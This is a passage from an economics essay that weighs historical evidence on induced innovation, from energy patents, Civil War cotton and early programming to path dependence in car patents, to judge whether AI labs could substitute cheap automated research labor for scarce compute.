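|---|---|---|---|
| Newell and colleagues | Electricity 24% and gas 69% dearer over 20 years | Prices explain 27–46% of efficiency gains in appliances on sale | 1 to 5 years, depending on the appliance |
| Popp | Energy price changes, 1970–94 | About 3.5% more energy patents for a 10% price rise | Half of the effect in under 4 years |
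| Ley and colleagues | Energy 10% dearer over five years | 3.4% more environmental innovations | Effect still growing at longer lags |
| Hanlon | Loss of most American cotton, 1861–65 | Patents for Indian-cotton machinery tripled | First patents within a year, peak in the third |
| Clemens and colleagues; Working Immigrants | End of the Bracero program | Adoption of machines, changes of crop | About two years for pickling cucumbers |
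| San | End of the Bracero program | More harvesting patents for exposed crops | Almost immediate, lasting over 15 years |
| Hornbeck and Naidu | Flood of 1927 | More capital and less labor on farms | Decades |

Inventors often began work within about a year of a price shock, but the full response usually took several years. Patents are dated by application, so they capture an early stage of the response, and users still have to build, buy and install the invention. The lags for appliances are as long as five years partly because they include redesign and production.

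Expectations probably also affected how quickly inventors responded. By 1862, *The Economist* was predicting that American cotton would stay scarcer and more expensive for some time after the war, perhaps forever. An inventor who believed that had good reason to start immediately. The end of the Bracero program came with even more warning, because the government had already made braceros more expensive to hire in 1962. AI companies that expect research labor to keep getting cheaper could begin adapting their methods before it does.

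### Short-run and long-run elasticities

Theory predicts that inputs replace each other more easily once methods have had time to adjust, and the data on energy fit this well. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) found that the year-to-year elasticity of substitution between energy and a combination of capital and labor in the American economy was close to zero, so when oil became expensive, firms could at first do very little to replace it. Energy-saving technical change rose sharply with the oil shocks of the 1970s, and over the long run it made energy much easier to replace. Casey's putty-clay model reproduces this difference between short-run and long-run substitution.

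Popp found that in 13 energy-intensive industries, new technologies induced by a rise in energy prices account for about a third of the short-run change in energy use, and the substitution of other inputs accounts for the rest. In simulations of a 10% energy tax, however, Popp (1998) found that innovation saves far more energy than substitution in the long run, because each year's research adds to the stock of techniques.

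Near-zero substitution in the short run is compatible with a wide range of long-run elasticities. If the short-run elasticity σ is zero, Acemoglu's formula gives a long-run elasticity of 0.5 without state dependence (δ = 0), 0.67 when δ is 0.5, and 1 only when δ is 1. The energy evidence therefore supports a large gap between short-run and long-run elasticities, but a large gap would not by itself remove the ceiling on AI progress.

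Economists have measured the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor far more often, and they disagree about it. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) uses data on individual plants to estimate it at 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing. This estimate includes both substitution within each plant and shifts of production between plants that use more or less capital. Epoch AI's researchers borrowed a value of about 0.7 for AI research, which is at the top of this range.

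Chirinko and Mallick (2017), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, estimated the long-run elasticity of substitution. They filtered the data to keep only slow movements, reasoning that firms have time to adjust to these. Their preferred estimate is 0.4. If the elasticity approached one as firms adjusted, as Jones proposed, this method should have produced an estimate closer to one.

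Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to Jones's value. Gechert and colleagues put it at 0.3 after correcting for certain methods that pushed the results up and for publication bias, since researchers appear to have published large estimates more readily than small ones.

These differences in elasticity would matter greatly if they applied to AI research. With the weight α at 0.5, unlimited labor could raise the pace of progress to at most 512 times today's at an elasticity of 0.9, 5 times at 0.7, 1.6 times at 0.4, and 1.3 times at 0.3. Nobody has shown that researchers and chips substitute for each other as workers and machines do, so these ceilings are not forecasts.

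When Popp replaced his measure of energy knowledge with a simple time trend, as most studies do, the estimated effect of prices on energy use grew to about the size of the substitution and induced innovation effects combined. Ordinary estimates may therefore already include some induced innovation. A forecaster who treats the 0.7 estimate from manufacturing data as the short-run value, then raises it to allow for new methods, could count part of the adjustment twice.

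### Doubts about the evidence

In *Induced Innovation in American Agriculture*, Olmstead and Rhode (1993) found that American agriculture, which once looked like the best case for induced innovation, fits the hypothesis poorly, especially region by region. Hayami and Ruttan had argued in 1970 that the United States developed labor-saving machinery because its farms had plenty of land and few workers, while Japan developed ways to get more from each acre. But national averages also change when farmers settle new land or grow different crops, even if nobody invents anything.

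Price shocks usually coincide with other changes that can affect innovation. The energy crises also brought government research money, efficiency standards and public concern about oil. Popp controlled for federal research spending, and Newell and colleagues controlled for standards, though only with a crude indicator for the years when the standards were being introduced. The results can depend heavily on what else a model includes. When Popp explained patenting with a time trend instead of the quality of existing knowledge, higher energy prices appeared to *reduce* energy research.

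*Explaining Long Run Changes in the Energy Intensity of the US Economy* points out that neither Newell and colleagues nor Popp measured how energy prices affected innovation unrelated to energy. Without that, we can't tell whether technology as a whole became biased toward saving energy. Ley and colleagues come closer to answering this, finding that a 10% price rise increases the ratio of environmental to other innovations by 4.8%. San and Hanlon compare affected with less affected technologies, which is a good way to detect a change of direction but can't show whether total invention rose or inventors only moved between fields.

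Patent counts are an uneven measure of innovation because many patents have almost no commercial value and inventors keep some of their best work secret. Counts can also mislead about technical progress. Before 1990, American regulations required most new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulfur dioxide from their smoke. Popp finds that inventors patented more scrubber technology under this rule than after tradable permits replaced it, but only the later patents made scrubbers remove more pollution. Hanlon checked for quality by counting only the patents whose owners paid to renew them after three years. These rose even more during the war, although the result is not statistically significant on his most cautious test.

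Patents would be nearly useless as evidence about AI research, because companies publish many of their methods or keep them secret instead of patenting them. Better evidence would be a record, like the Sears catalogs, of the experimental procedures labs could have used at each date, how much labor and compute each would have required, and which ones the labs chose.

### From farms and mills to AI labs

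The shocks in these studies were much smaller than the one forecasters imagine for AI. Energy prices rose by tens of percent over two decades, and oil prices rose severalfold, whereas research labor could become a hundred times cheaper relative to compute. Taken literally, Popp's elasticity implies that a hundredfold price change would raise the share of research devoted to saving the expensive input about fivefold, which is impossible if that share already exceeds a fifth. The estimates are therefore a fair guide to the first few doublings of the relative price at most.

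Human inventors also build careers on particular subjects, which delays their move to new ones. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, found that very few people patent both clean and dirty energy technologies. They estimate that raising the price of natural gas by the social cost of carbon, the damage done by its emissions, would increase clean patenting by only about a third over the medium run. An automated researcher that knows the whole field could presumably change topics in minutes, so this delay may largely disappear.

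Popp's median lag would still have to shrink almost a hundredfold to fit into the two weeks that Forethought considers possible. Part of that reduction may be easy, because some of the lag reflected slow changes in what people expected, and some of the delay in other studies came from replacing equipment. Newell and colleagues cite an estimate that redesigning and retooling for a single appliance model took a year and a half to two years, but AI labs have no factories to refit.

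During the war, the cotton machinery firm Dobson & Barlow took orders to alter at least 1,085 existing carding machines, and patents for carding improvements rose first. Gins took longer because inventors had to develop new machines. The firm had apparently never made a gin before the war, and it then went through four designs in about four years. Similarly, AI labs could probably start checking runs more closely well before they learned to extrapolate reliably from small experiments, which may take several attempts.

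## A historical case: programming when machine time was expensive

Early programming resembles AI research more than farming or cotton spinning does, because both combine human thought with scarce computer time. From about 1949 to 1970, an hour on a large computer cost tens or hundreds of times as much as an hour of a programmer's work. Programmers developed habits that saved machine time, and gave many of them up as computing became cheaper.

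### What an hour cost

In 1955 Barry Boehm, a mathematics student who later became an authority on software costs, took a summer job at Convair, a maker of aircraft and rockets in San Diego. His supervisor walked him into the company's room-sized computer and told him that Convair was paying $600 an hour for the machine and would pay him $2 an hour, so he should act accordingly. Boehm tells the story in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Barry Boehm* (2017).

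Ratios for later years are rougher. An average IBM 709 system rented for $55,200 a month, according to BRL's *IBM 709* (1961), an entry in a US Army survey of computers, as quoted by brian (2010). Over 22 eight-hour days, that comes to about $314 an hour. Business Automation's *EDP Salary Study* (1969) gives a national average of $303 a week, or about $7.60 an hour, for the head of a data-processing department, and an ordinary programmer in 1961 presumably earned less. Butler Lampson's *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* (1967) puts commercial machine time at about $350 an hour and a programmer's time at $10 or more.

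| Year | Machine | Cost of a machine-hour | Cost of an hour of labor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | UNIVAC ERA 1103 | $600 | $2 (a student's wage) | 300 |
| 1961 | IBM 709 | $314 | Under $7.60 (a manager's wage in 1969) | Over 40 |
| 1967 | Commercial time-sharing system | $350 | At least $10 (cost to the employer) | At most 35 |

The labor figures measure different things, so the table probably exaggerates the fall in the ratio. But it understates how much cheaper computing became, because later machines did far more in an hour.

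### Habits that saved machine time

At Convair, one minute of machine time cost as much as five hours of Boehm's work. He therefore executed his programs by hand before running them, a practice that became known as desk-checking, and prepared thorough test cases. His first assignment was a routine that computed arctangents by summing a series, and he had to work through the terms on paper until the sum converged.

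Desk-checking was worthwhile because mistakes were so common. Maurice Wilkes, David Wheeler and Stanley Gill, who worked on the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, warned in their 1951 textbook that a program rarely worked the first time (quoted in Cox, 2008, *The Discovery of Debugging*). Alan Turing, in his programming handbook for the Manchester computer, advised users to check a printed copy of their punched tape for errors.

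When a program did fail, the Cambridge programmers ran a "post-mortem" routine that printed the contents of the computer's store, then looked for the mistake in the printout while someone else used the machine. Other groups soon took an interest in these routines. LEO Archive's *74434 File of Check Routines* lists a note on them dated 9 March 1951, among the papers of a British catering company that was building its own office computer. Convair was less strict about machine time. Boehm could watch the display of the computer's memory while his program ran, and if one spot glowed too brightly, he knew the program was stuck in a loop and switched it off.

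The Cambridge group also kept a library of tested subroutines, short programs for common calculations that anyone could reuse. In the second edition of their textbook, *The Preparation of Programs for an Electronic Digital Computer*, Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill (1957) recalled that they had expected most of their methods to carry over to other machines. A library saves both the labor of writing a routine and the machine time needed to test it. Programmers would have wanted one at almost any relative price of labor and machine time, so the library is weak evidence that expensive machine time changed how they worked.

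Batch processing is better evidence, because it saved machine time by making programmers wait. A programmer handed in a deck of punched cards with written instructions, the computer's operators ran the waiting jobs one after another, and the programmer came back later for the results. If Boehm had instead sat thinking at the console for ten minutes while the machine did nothing, it would have cost Convair $100, as much as 50 hours of his pay. Lampson observed that a 50% difference in turnaround time, the wait for results, could drastically change programmers' performance and morale.

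Programmers also put a lot of effort into making their code run fast. John Backus, who led the development of FORTRAN at IBM, wrote in a memoir of the period (1976) that a programmer had to use "every trick" to justify the large cost of running a program. Most people wrote in machine code or assembly language, which gives short names to the machine's instructions. More convenient notations existed, but Backus (1981) wrote in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that the systems that handled them slowed the computer down five- to tenfold.

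Nobody seems to have measured how much machine time these habits saved, but Backus's figures give a rough upper limit on what more desk-checking could have added. Even with these habits, debugging took up a quarter to a half of computer time in 1954. If programmers had checked their code so well that they needed no debugging runs, the time available for useful work would have risen by between a third and 100%.

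### FORTRAN's cost case

Backus proposed FORTRAN to his manager in late 1953, largely on economic grounds. The programmers at a typical computer center cost at least as much as the computer. If half of the center's budget went to staff and half of the computer's time went to debugging, programming and debugging together made up three quarters of the center's costs. Backus expected that share to keep rising as computers got cheaper.

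Labor was the larger cost, even though a machine-hour was much more expensive than a programmer-hour, because a center with one computer employed many programmers. If a machine-hour costs 35 times as much as a programmer-hour, and the machine and staff work the same hours, a center with 35 programmers spends as much on programmers as on the machine. In Kennedy's theory, an input's share of total cost determines how much it is worth improving, and by that measure there was already a strong incentive to save labor in 1954. Similarly, an AI lab might run so many automated researchers that labor still took up much of its budget even after a researcher-hour became very cheap.

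FORTRAN could cut costs only if it did not waste too much machine time. Backus, Beeber and colleagues, in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957), put the cost of preparing a typical scientific problem at about two thirds of the cost of solving it. Suppose the remaining third went on running the finished program. A language that halved the cost of preparation but also made the program run half as fast would have saved nothing:

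(1/2 × 2/3) + (2 × 1/3) = 1

If programs had run five times slower, running them alone would have cost 5/3 of the original total, so the language would have lost money even if programming had become free. A slow program could still save money if people ran it only a few times. In a passage reposted in the forum thread *Anecdotal Fortran*, Backus argued that Speedcode, an earlier IBM system that produced slow programs, was often the more economical choice.

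Backus and his colleagues believed that users might well reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. The IBM 704 made their task harder. On earlier machines, slow routines for floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers, took up most of the running time and hid other inefficiencies. The 704 had circuits that did this arithmetic ten times faster, so wasted steps elsewhere in a program would now be noticeable.

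They therefore put most of their effort into the compiler, the program that translates FORTRAN into machine code. In 1954 they predicted that it would apply complex techniques that a human coder would have "neither the time nor inclination to derive or apply", and Backus later judged the prediction correct. This part of the history most resembles what forecasters expect in AI research, because once a machine could do the tedious work of optimizing code, it became worth saving machine time in ways that had cost too much by hand.

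Programmers took up FORTRAN quickly. By 1958, after about a year and a half of use, it was probably producing over half of the new instructions for the 704. It saved labor with little loss of machine time, so many centers would have welcomed it at 1955 prices too, but they did not yet have a good enough compiler.

### Time-sharing on trial

In a time-sharing system, many people use one computer from separate terminals. The computer runs each person's program in turn for a fraction of a second, so users can stop and think without leaving the computer idle. By the mid-1960s, managers were arguing over whether to switch from batch processing to time-sharing. Critics said time-sharing wasted computing power on moving programs in and out of memory and made programmers careless. Supporters replied that it saved enough labor to pay for the extra equipment.

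In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966) described the first controlled experiments they knew of that compared the two ways of working. In the main experiment, 12 programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one to solve algebraic equations and one to find the way through a maze. The programmers debugged one program online, at a time-sharing terminal, and the other offline, by submitting written requests and waiting two hours for each result. That wait was considerably shorter than at most batch centers. A second experiment gave nine trainees easier problems. In the offline condition, they had to leave the terminal after every attempted run and usually waited only minutes for another turn.

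| Task | Person-hours online | Person-hours offline | Machine seconds online | Machine seconds offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (experienced) | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1,266 | 907 |
| Maze (experienced) | 4.0 | 12.3 | 229 | 191 |
| Sorting (trainees) | 0.7 | 4.7 | 11 | 109 |
| Cube puzzle (trainees) | 9.2 | 13.6 | 290 | 875 |

The experienced programmers who worked offline used 28% less machine time on the algebra program and 17% less on the maze than those who worked online. But they spent 46% more of their own time on the algebra program and three times as much on the maze.

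Whether online or offline debugging was cheaper depended on the price of machine time relative to labor. At Lampson's prices, debugging the algebra program cost about $470 online and $590 offline, and debugging the maze program cost $62 online and $142 offline. If a machine-hour had cost 300 times as much as a person-hour, as at Convair, offline debugging would have been cheaper for the algebra program, at the equivalent of 126 person-hours compared with 140 online. The maze program would still have been cheaper to debug online. This is only an illustration, because time-sharing did not exist at Convair in 1955.

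The saving in machine time is less certain than it looks in the table. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6. With so much variation and such a small sample, Sackman and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference in machine time. The difference in person-hours became clear only after they adjusted for coding skill. The trainees, by contrast, used much more machine time offline. Sackman and colleagues suggested that the experienced programmers might have deliberately used machine time on trial and error to save themselves effort, whereas the trainees might have lost track of the problem between runs. They thought either or both explanations could be right.

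The person-hours also include time spent waiting for results. The 15.7-hour gap on the algebra program equals about eight two-hour waits, during which a programmer in an ordinary job could have done other work. The offline programmers also were not charged for machine time. They had a reason to submit fewer runs, but no particular reason to make each run short. A lab that charged its researchers for compute might get a larger saving.

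Lampson objected that the system in the experiments was a poor example of time-sharing. After correcting even one line, a programmer had to retranslate the whole program, which could take 10 or 15 minutes at the terminal. On better systems, the same change took about 10 seconds. He estimated that a well-designed system could keep an inactive user connected for about 50 cents an hour. A programmer who kept a whole $350-an-hour machine waiting would have cost 700 times as much. Most of that difference came from a better way of sharing computers rather than from a fall in their price.

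### Boehm's chart

In May 1973 Boehm published a chart of how spending on computer systems had shifted from hardware to software. It showed software's share rising from under a fifth in 1955 to most of the total by the early 1970s, and projected a further rise. People have often cited the chart as evidence that programmers now cost far more than machines.

The chart rested on little evidence. Shape of Code's *Cost ratio for bespoke hardware+software* (2019) points out that the chart covers custom command and control systems for the US Air Force, and that its later part is a projection. Shape of Code's *Hardware/Software cost ratio folklore* (2023) adds that neither Boehm's article nor an earlier Air Force report with the same chart identifies the projects it is based on. The chart also fits poorly with Backus, who put staff at half or more of a computer center's costs in 1954. The two may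 have counted different things, since custom military hardware was expensive and a computer center's staff did more than develop new systems. The direction of the change is plausible, but the chart is too unreliable to use for estimating an elasticity of substitution.

### Running the history in reverse

As machine time became cheaper relative to labor, programmers in this period moved toward methods that used more of it. AI labs would face the opposite change. The machine-saving habits of the 1950s therefore suggest where labs might end up, but this history has no example of programmers who had plenty of computing power and then learned to do without it.

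Automated researchers could revive some of the old habits, such as working through code line by line before running it and studying the records of a failed run without leaving chips idle. The gain would probably be modest. A 28% cut in machine time, the largest that the experienced programmers achieved offline, is equivalent to having about 39% more chips. The ratio of labor to machine time differed between online and offline work by a factor of two for the algebra program and almost four for the maze, far less than the hundredfold rise in labor relative to compute that forecasters imagine.

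Desk-checking also can't fully replace experiments. Given enough patience, Boehm could work out on paper exactly what his arctangent program would do. An AI researcher can find a mistake in a training program by checking it on paper, but can't work out how capable the model will be without training it. Careful checking can therefore save only the compute that labs lose to faulty runs.

How quickly programming changed depended on what each change required. IBM released FORTRAN in 1957, a little over three years after Backus proposed it, and it spread within months. The move away from batch processing took much longer because computing centers needed new equipment and operating software. Managers were still arguing about the move more than a decade after Boehm's summer at Convair.

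Cheaper machine time was only one cause of these changes. Faster circuits, larger memories and better compilers also made machine-intensive ways of working more attractive, and engineers would have developed many of these improvements whatever programmers were paid. Ahmad warned about this kind of uneven technical progress.

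## Studies of path dependence: can research stay with compute-heavy methods?

Labs may keep refining compute-heavy research methods after compute becomes relatively expensive, because they have already spent years improving them. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that earlier research affects which research is worth doing next.

Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proposed one reason for path dependence in 1969. They thought technical progress was more likely to be localized, improving the technique in use and perhaps a few similar ones, than to raise productivity at every mix of capital and labor, as economists then usually assumed. They mainly had learning by doing in mind, as Acemoglu explains, but they also saw that a firm doing deliberate research must decide "which technique should we improve?" A lab that has done hundreds of large training runs is good at them, but may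 have learned little that would help it manage with small ones.

Techniques can also become more attractive as more people adopt them. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models a choice between two new technologies, A and B. Half of the adopters prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each adoption makes a technology more valuable to later adopters. Suppose adopters value their preferred technology 10 points more than the other, and each earlier adoption adds one point to a technology's value. Once A leads by 11 adoptions, even people who prefer B choose A, so B never gains another user. If A begins with a lead of five, A wins 73% of the time.

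When two competing technologies improve at different rates, the one that wins can be the one that would have been worse in the long run. A small subsidy to the loser won't help, because the subsidy has to be large enough to close the whole gap. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) adds that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

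### A head start in numbers

Suppose a lab has a compute-heavy method that takes 1,000 chip-hours per study and almost no labor. At $2 per chip-hour, a study costs $2,000. A compute-saving method would take 250 chip-hours and 35 hours of labor, which comes to $4,000 if labor costs $100 an hour. The lab has one team to improve its methods, and work on one method doesn't improve the other. A year of work would cut the cost of the mature compute-heavy method by 10% or the cost of the undeveloped compute-saving one by 25%.

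| Year | Cost per study if the team refines the compute-heavy method | Cost of the compute-saving method if the team refines that instead | What the lab then pays per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 | $1,800 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 2 | $1,620 | $2,250 | $2,000 |
| 3 | $1,458 | $1,688 | $1,688 |
| 4 | $1,312 | $1,266 | $1,266 |
| 5 | $1,181 | $949 | $949 |
| 6 | $1,063 | $712 | $712 |
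| 7 | $957 | $534 | $534 |

Refining the compute-saving method leaves the lab worse off for three years. If the lab runs the same number of studies every year, it recovers those losses only in the seventh year. A lab that looks only three years ahead will therefore keep refining the compute-heavy method.

Cheaper labor can move research away from the compute-heavy method, but the longer research has stayed with that method, the further the price of labor must fall. At the start, the compute-saving method becomes cheaper to use once labor costs less than about $43 an hour. After five years of work on the compute-heavy method, the threshold drops to about $19, and after eight years to about $10. A hundredfold fall in the price of labor would bring it well below all of these thresholds. Halving the price to $50 an hour would not bring it below any of them, although a lab would then need to look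 only one year ahead to see that switching pays.

The compute-heavy method also gets more efficient, needing less than half as many chip-hours after seven years. A lab locked in to it can therefore still reduce its compute per study, but by less than it could with the compute-saving method.

A real AI company might be less short-sighted than this. Arthur's adopters act separately and nobody owns the technologies, whereas a company that expects to keep the gains from a new method has a reason to wait for them. But the company would not know in advance that the new method will improve by 25% a year, and competition may also shorten its horizon. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews a theoretical model in which firms race toward the discoveries that pay soonest and neglect lines of research with larger long-term benefits.

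Acemoglu's state dependence, δ, has a similar effect. In his 2002 model, the reward for doing research on technology 1 instead of technology 2 is proportional to

(A₁/A₂)^(δ − 1/ε)

where A₁ and A₂ are the two technologies' levels and ε is the elasticity of substitution between the things they produce. If the exponent is positive, a growing lead attracts still more research to the leader. That can't happen between labor and compute when they are complements, because ε is then below one.

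But two methods of answering the same research question are close substitutes. With ε at 4 and δ at 0.5, a tenfold lead makes work on the leading method 1.8 times as rewarding as work on the other. Labs could therefore have strong reasons to save compute and still concentrate their effort on one compute-heavy method.

### Clean and dirty cars

The best evidence on how history and prices compare as influences on innovation comes from the car industry. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied inventions patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan, a requirement that filters out most trivial ones. This left 6,419 "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and 18,652 "dirty" ones, for combustion engines.

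Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because of taxes, and carmakers sell in different countries. Aghion and colleagues used these differences to calculate a separate fuel price for each of 3,412 firms and individual inventors, weighting each country's price by how much the firm or inventor had patented there before 1986. They studied patenting from 1986 to 2005, controlling for lasting differences between firms and for events that affected all firms in a given year.

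A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. A firm's past patents also predicted its new ones. A firm with a 10% larger stock of clean patents produced about 3% more new clean patents. A 10% larger stock of dirty patents was associated with over 5% more new dirty patents but only a little over 1% more clean ones. A firm also produced 1.7% fewer clean patents when other firms in the countries where its inventors worked had a 10% larger stock of dirty patents.

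By these estimates, a firm with ten times the usual stock of dirty patents would produce about 62% fewer clean patents for each dirty one, and an 87% higher fuel price would offset that. If AI research behaved similarly, a hundredfold change in the relative price of labor and compute would easily outweigh the head start of compute-heavy methods. I wouldn't rely much on this rough comparison, because it leaves out the influence of neighboring firms and because fuel prices in the data typically varied by only about 11% after the controls.

 

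Aghion and colleagues also simulated future patenting. With fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean patents would overtake the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 40% rise in fuel prices would bring that forward to 2020. When they removed the effects of past patents from the simulation, the gap between clean and dirty patents was narrower at unchanged prices, but the 40% rise did much less to close it. Past patents therefore slow the shift to clean research at first, but speed it up once it is under way.

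Fuel-efficient combustion engines are also relevant to AI because they resemble a compute-heavy method that labs have made more efficient. Higher fuel prices increase the incentive to invent such engines, but they also shrink the market for combustion cars in general. The study estimated that a 10% rise in fuel prices increased patents for these engines by about 3%, though this effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Patents for other combustion technology fell by about 8%.

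### Fast shifts and large shifts

New technologies often borrow from the ones they replace. The first Tesla prototype, for example, was a petrol car with its engine removed and batteries installed. Donald (2023), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, modeled this borrowing and used patent citations to estimate its extent. Borrowing speeds up a shift between technologies by helping the lagging one catch up, but it also makes the final shift smaller by keeping the favored one from pulling far ahead.

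A simplified version shows the trade-off between the size of a shift and its speed. Suppose a change in prices pushes research toward clean technology by one unit a year, and a fraction h of the existing shift carries over to the next year. The shift eventually reaches 1/(1−h) units. If h is 0.5, the total is 2 units, and half of it arrives within a year. If h is 0.99, the total is 100 units, but the first half takes 69 years. If h exceeds one, the balance between the technologies never settles, and only a very large push can change which one comes to dominate.

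Donald finds that American transport and electricity are on the stable side of the boundary, but close to it. A carbon price of $51 a ton plus a 30% subsidy for clean innovation would more than double the prevalence of clean technology in both sectors. The transition would have a half-life of 121 years in transport and 127 years in electricity.

Those half-lives reflect the pace of human research in two slow industries, so they are not forecasts for AI, but the trade-off between the speed and size of a shift may carry over. Small-scale experiments use much of the same code, data and statistical knowledge as large ones. If compute-saving research can draw heavily on this shared base, labs could move to compute-saving methods quickly but not very far. A shift that is both fast and large would need some other source of speed, such as automated researchers completing many more rounds of invention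 in a year.

In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues show that when clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes, temporary taxes can permanently redirect research from dirty to clean technologies, and that delaying intervention lengthens the transition. By the same logic, a chip shortage of a few years could lead labs to develop compute-saving methods that they keep using after it ends.

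### Seventy years of cheaper compute

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, only for simpler methods with more computation to overtake them. A chess program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced systems that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

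Sutton's main explanation is the falling cost of computation, which fits Hicks well. Compute kept getting cheaper relative to researchers' time, and the methods that used more of it won. Sutton concedes that if the available compute were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. A software intelligence explosion assumes constant compute, at least for a while.

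He also claims that hand-built knowledge eventually plateaus and gets in the way of further progress, whatever the price of compute. His examples can't separate this explanation from the one based on prices, because compute was getting cheaper throughout. They also concern what researchers build into an AI system, not how they test it. The Olmo 3 team trained a compute-heavy kind of model but used tiny models to choose its data.

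### Architectures, chips and habits

Hooker (2020) argues instead, in *The Hardware Lottery*, that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Researchers had invented most of the components of deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but general-purpose processors ran them poorly. The networks became successful only after researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

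Lock-in can also work against compute-heavy methods, as it did in this episode. The field had settled on hand-written rules and on LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited them, and this held back a method that needed far more computation.

Chipmakers now design for matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, which could put methods that rely on other operations at a disadvantage. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Chips tuned for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, a different way of generating text, even if it would be better in the long run.

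Lock-in to an architecture doesn't necessarily affect how labs combine labor and compute. A lab could replace the Transformer with something twice as efficient and still use labor and compute in the same proportions. Hardware is harder to change. Hooker writes that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that it is worth making only if it will be used for more than three years. Researchers have some influence over hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which also creates a market for those chips.

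The lock-in that matters most for substitution between labor and compute is to a way of doing research. For example, a lab may habitually settle questions with many training runs when more thought beforehand would do. Habits should be easier to change than chips, but current ones suit a world where researchers are expensive, and labs' software, job descriptions and staff training are all built around them.

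### What the publication record can tell

Direct data on research habits are scarce, so the closest substitute is data on research topics. Klinger and colleagues collected 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020 and sorted the abstracts of those on AI into several hundred topics. By several measures, the diversity of topics had stagnated in recent years, even though 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018. Research involving companies was less diverse than academic research, was cited more, and concentrated on deep learning methods that need large amounts of data and computation.

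Universities have far fewer chips than industry. According to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), teams drawn only from industry trained about 81% of large-scale models in 2022. One academic project that used the supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory still had less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industrial model.

These findings fit the theory of induced innovation, since the groups with less compute per researcher work on less compute-intensive topics. But they support it only weakly, because universities also have different aims from companies, and companies may not publish their compute-saving methods. A count of topics also doesn't measure how much labor and compute went into each paper.

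If compute-saving methods tend to originate in universities, losing researchers to industry could slow their development. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new PhDs go straight into industry. It also notes that some academic teams have replicated industrial advances with limited resources, which suggests that some academics still know how to work with few chips.

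### Better methods, or only luckier ones?

Compute-heavy methods may dominate because they work better. Diversity would stagnate if the field had locked in to an inferior approach, but also if it had found a good one and stopped exploring bad ones. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. If compute-heavy methods are better, cheap labor may uncover few neglected alternatives, and the compute bottleneck will be harder to ease.

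Abundant automated labor would at least make it cheaper to test neglected methods. Hooker describes how hard it is to move an algorithm from one kind of chip to another, because the chips support different operations and programmers have tuned the underlying code to one kind of chip. This is skilled, tedious work. If rewriting the software for a neglected method took 5,000 hours, it would cost $500,000 at $100 an hour and $5,000 at $1 an hour.

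With labor at $1 an hour, the lab in the worked example could afford a second team and would no longer have to choose between methods. The compute-saving method would cost $535 per study from the first day. Automated researchers might still be biased toward compute-heavy methods, since they learn from a literature in which compute-heavy work by companies is especially influential.

A neglected method will often do badly in early trials, as neural networks did for decades. A lab may therefore have to use scarce chip time on several rounds of experiments before it can tell whether a method is bad or just undeveloped.

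## Data from AI companies: how labor and compute are combined

Data on how AI companies have combined labor and compute as prices changed would be better evidence than analogies to farms, mills and carmakers, but the companies publish little of it. Whitfill and Wu pieced together the available information and produced the first estimates of the elasticity of substitution σ for leading AI companies. One version of their calculation implies that labor and compute are strong substitutes, while the other implies that they are almost perfect complements.

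### Two versions of one regression

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, in each case up to 2024. In logarithms, the condition for minimizing cost is a straight line:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, L is the number of employees, w is their wage, r is the price of a unit of compute, and σ is the slope. Each company has its own constant, so a company's consistently high use of compute per employee doesn't affect the slope. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that when wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee.

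The other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. These need more compute as the largest training runs grow, which adds a term to the equation:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1−σ) · ln(K_train) + constant

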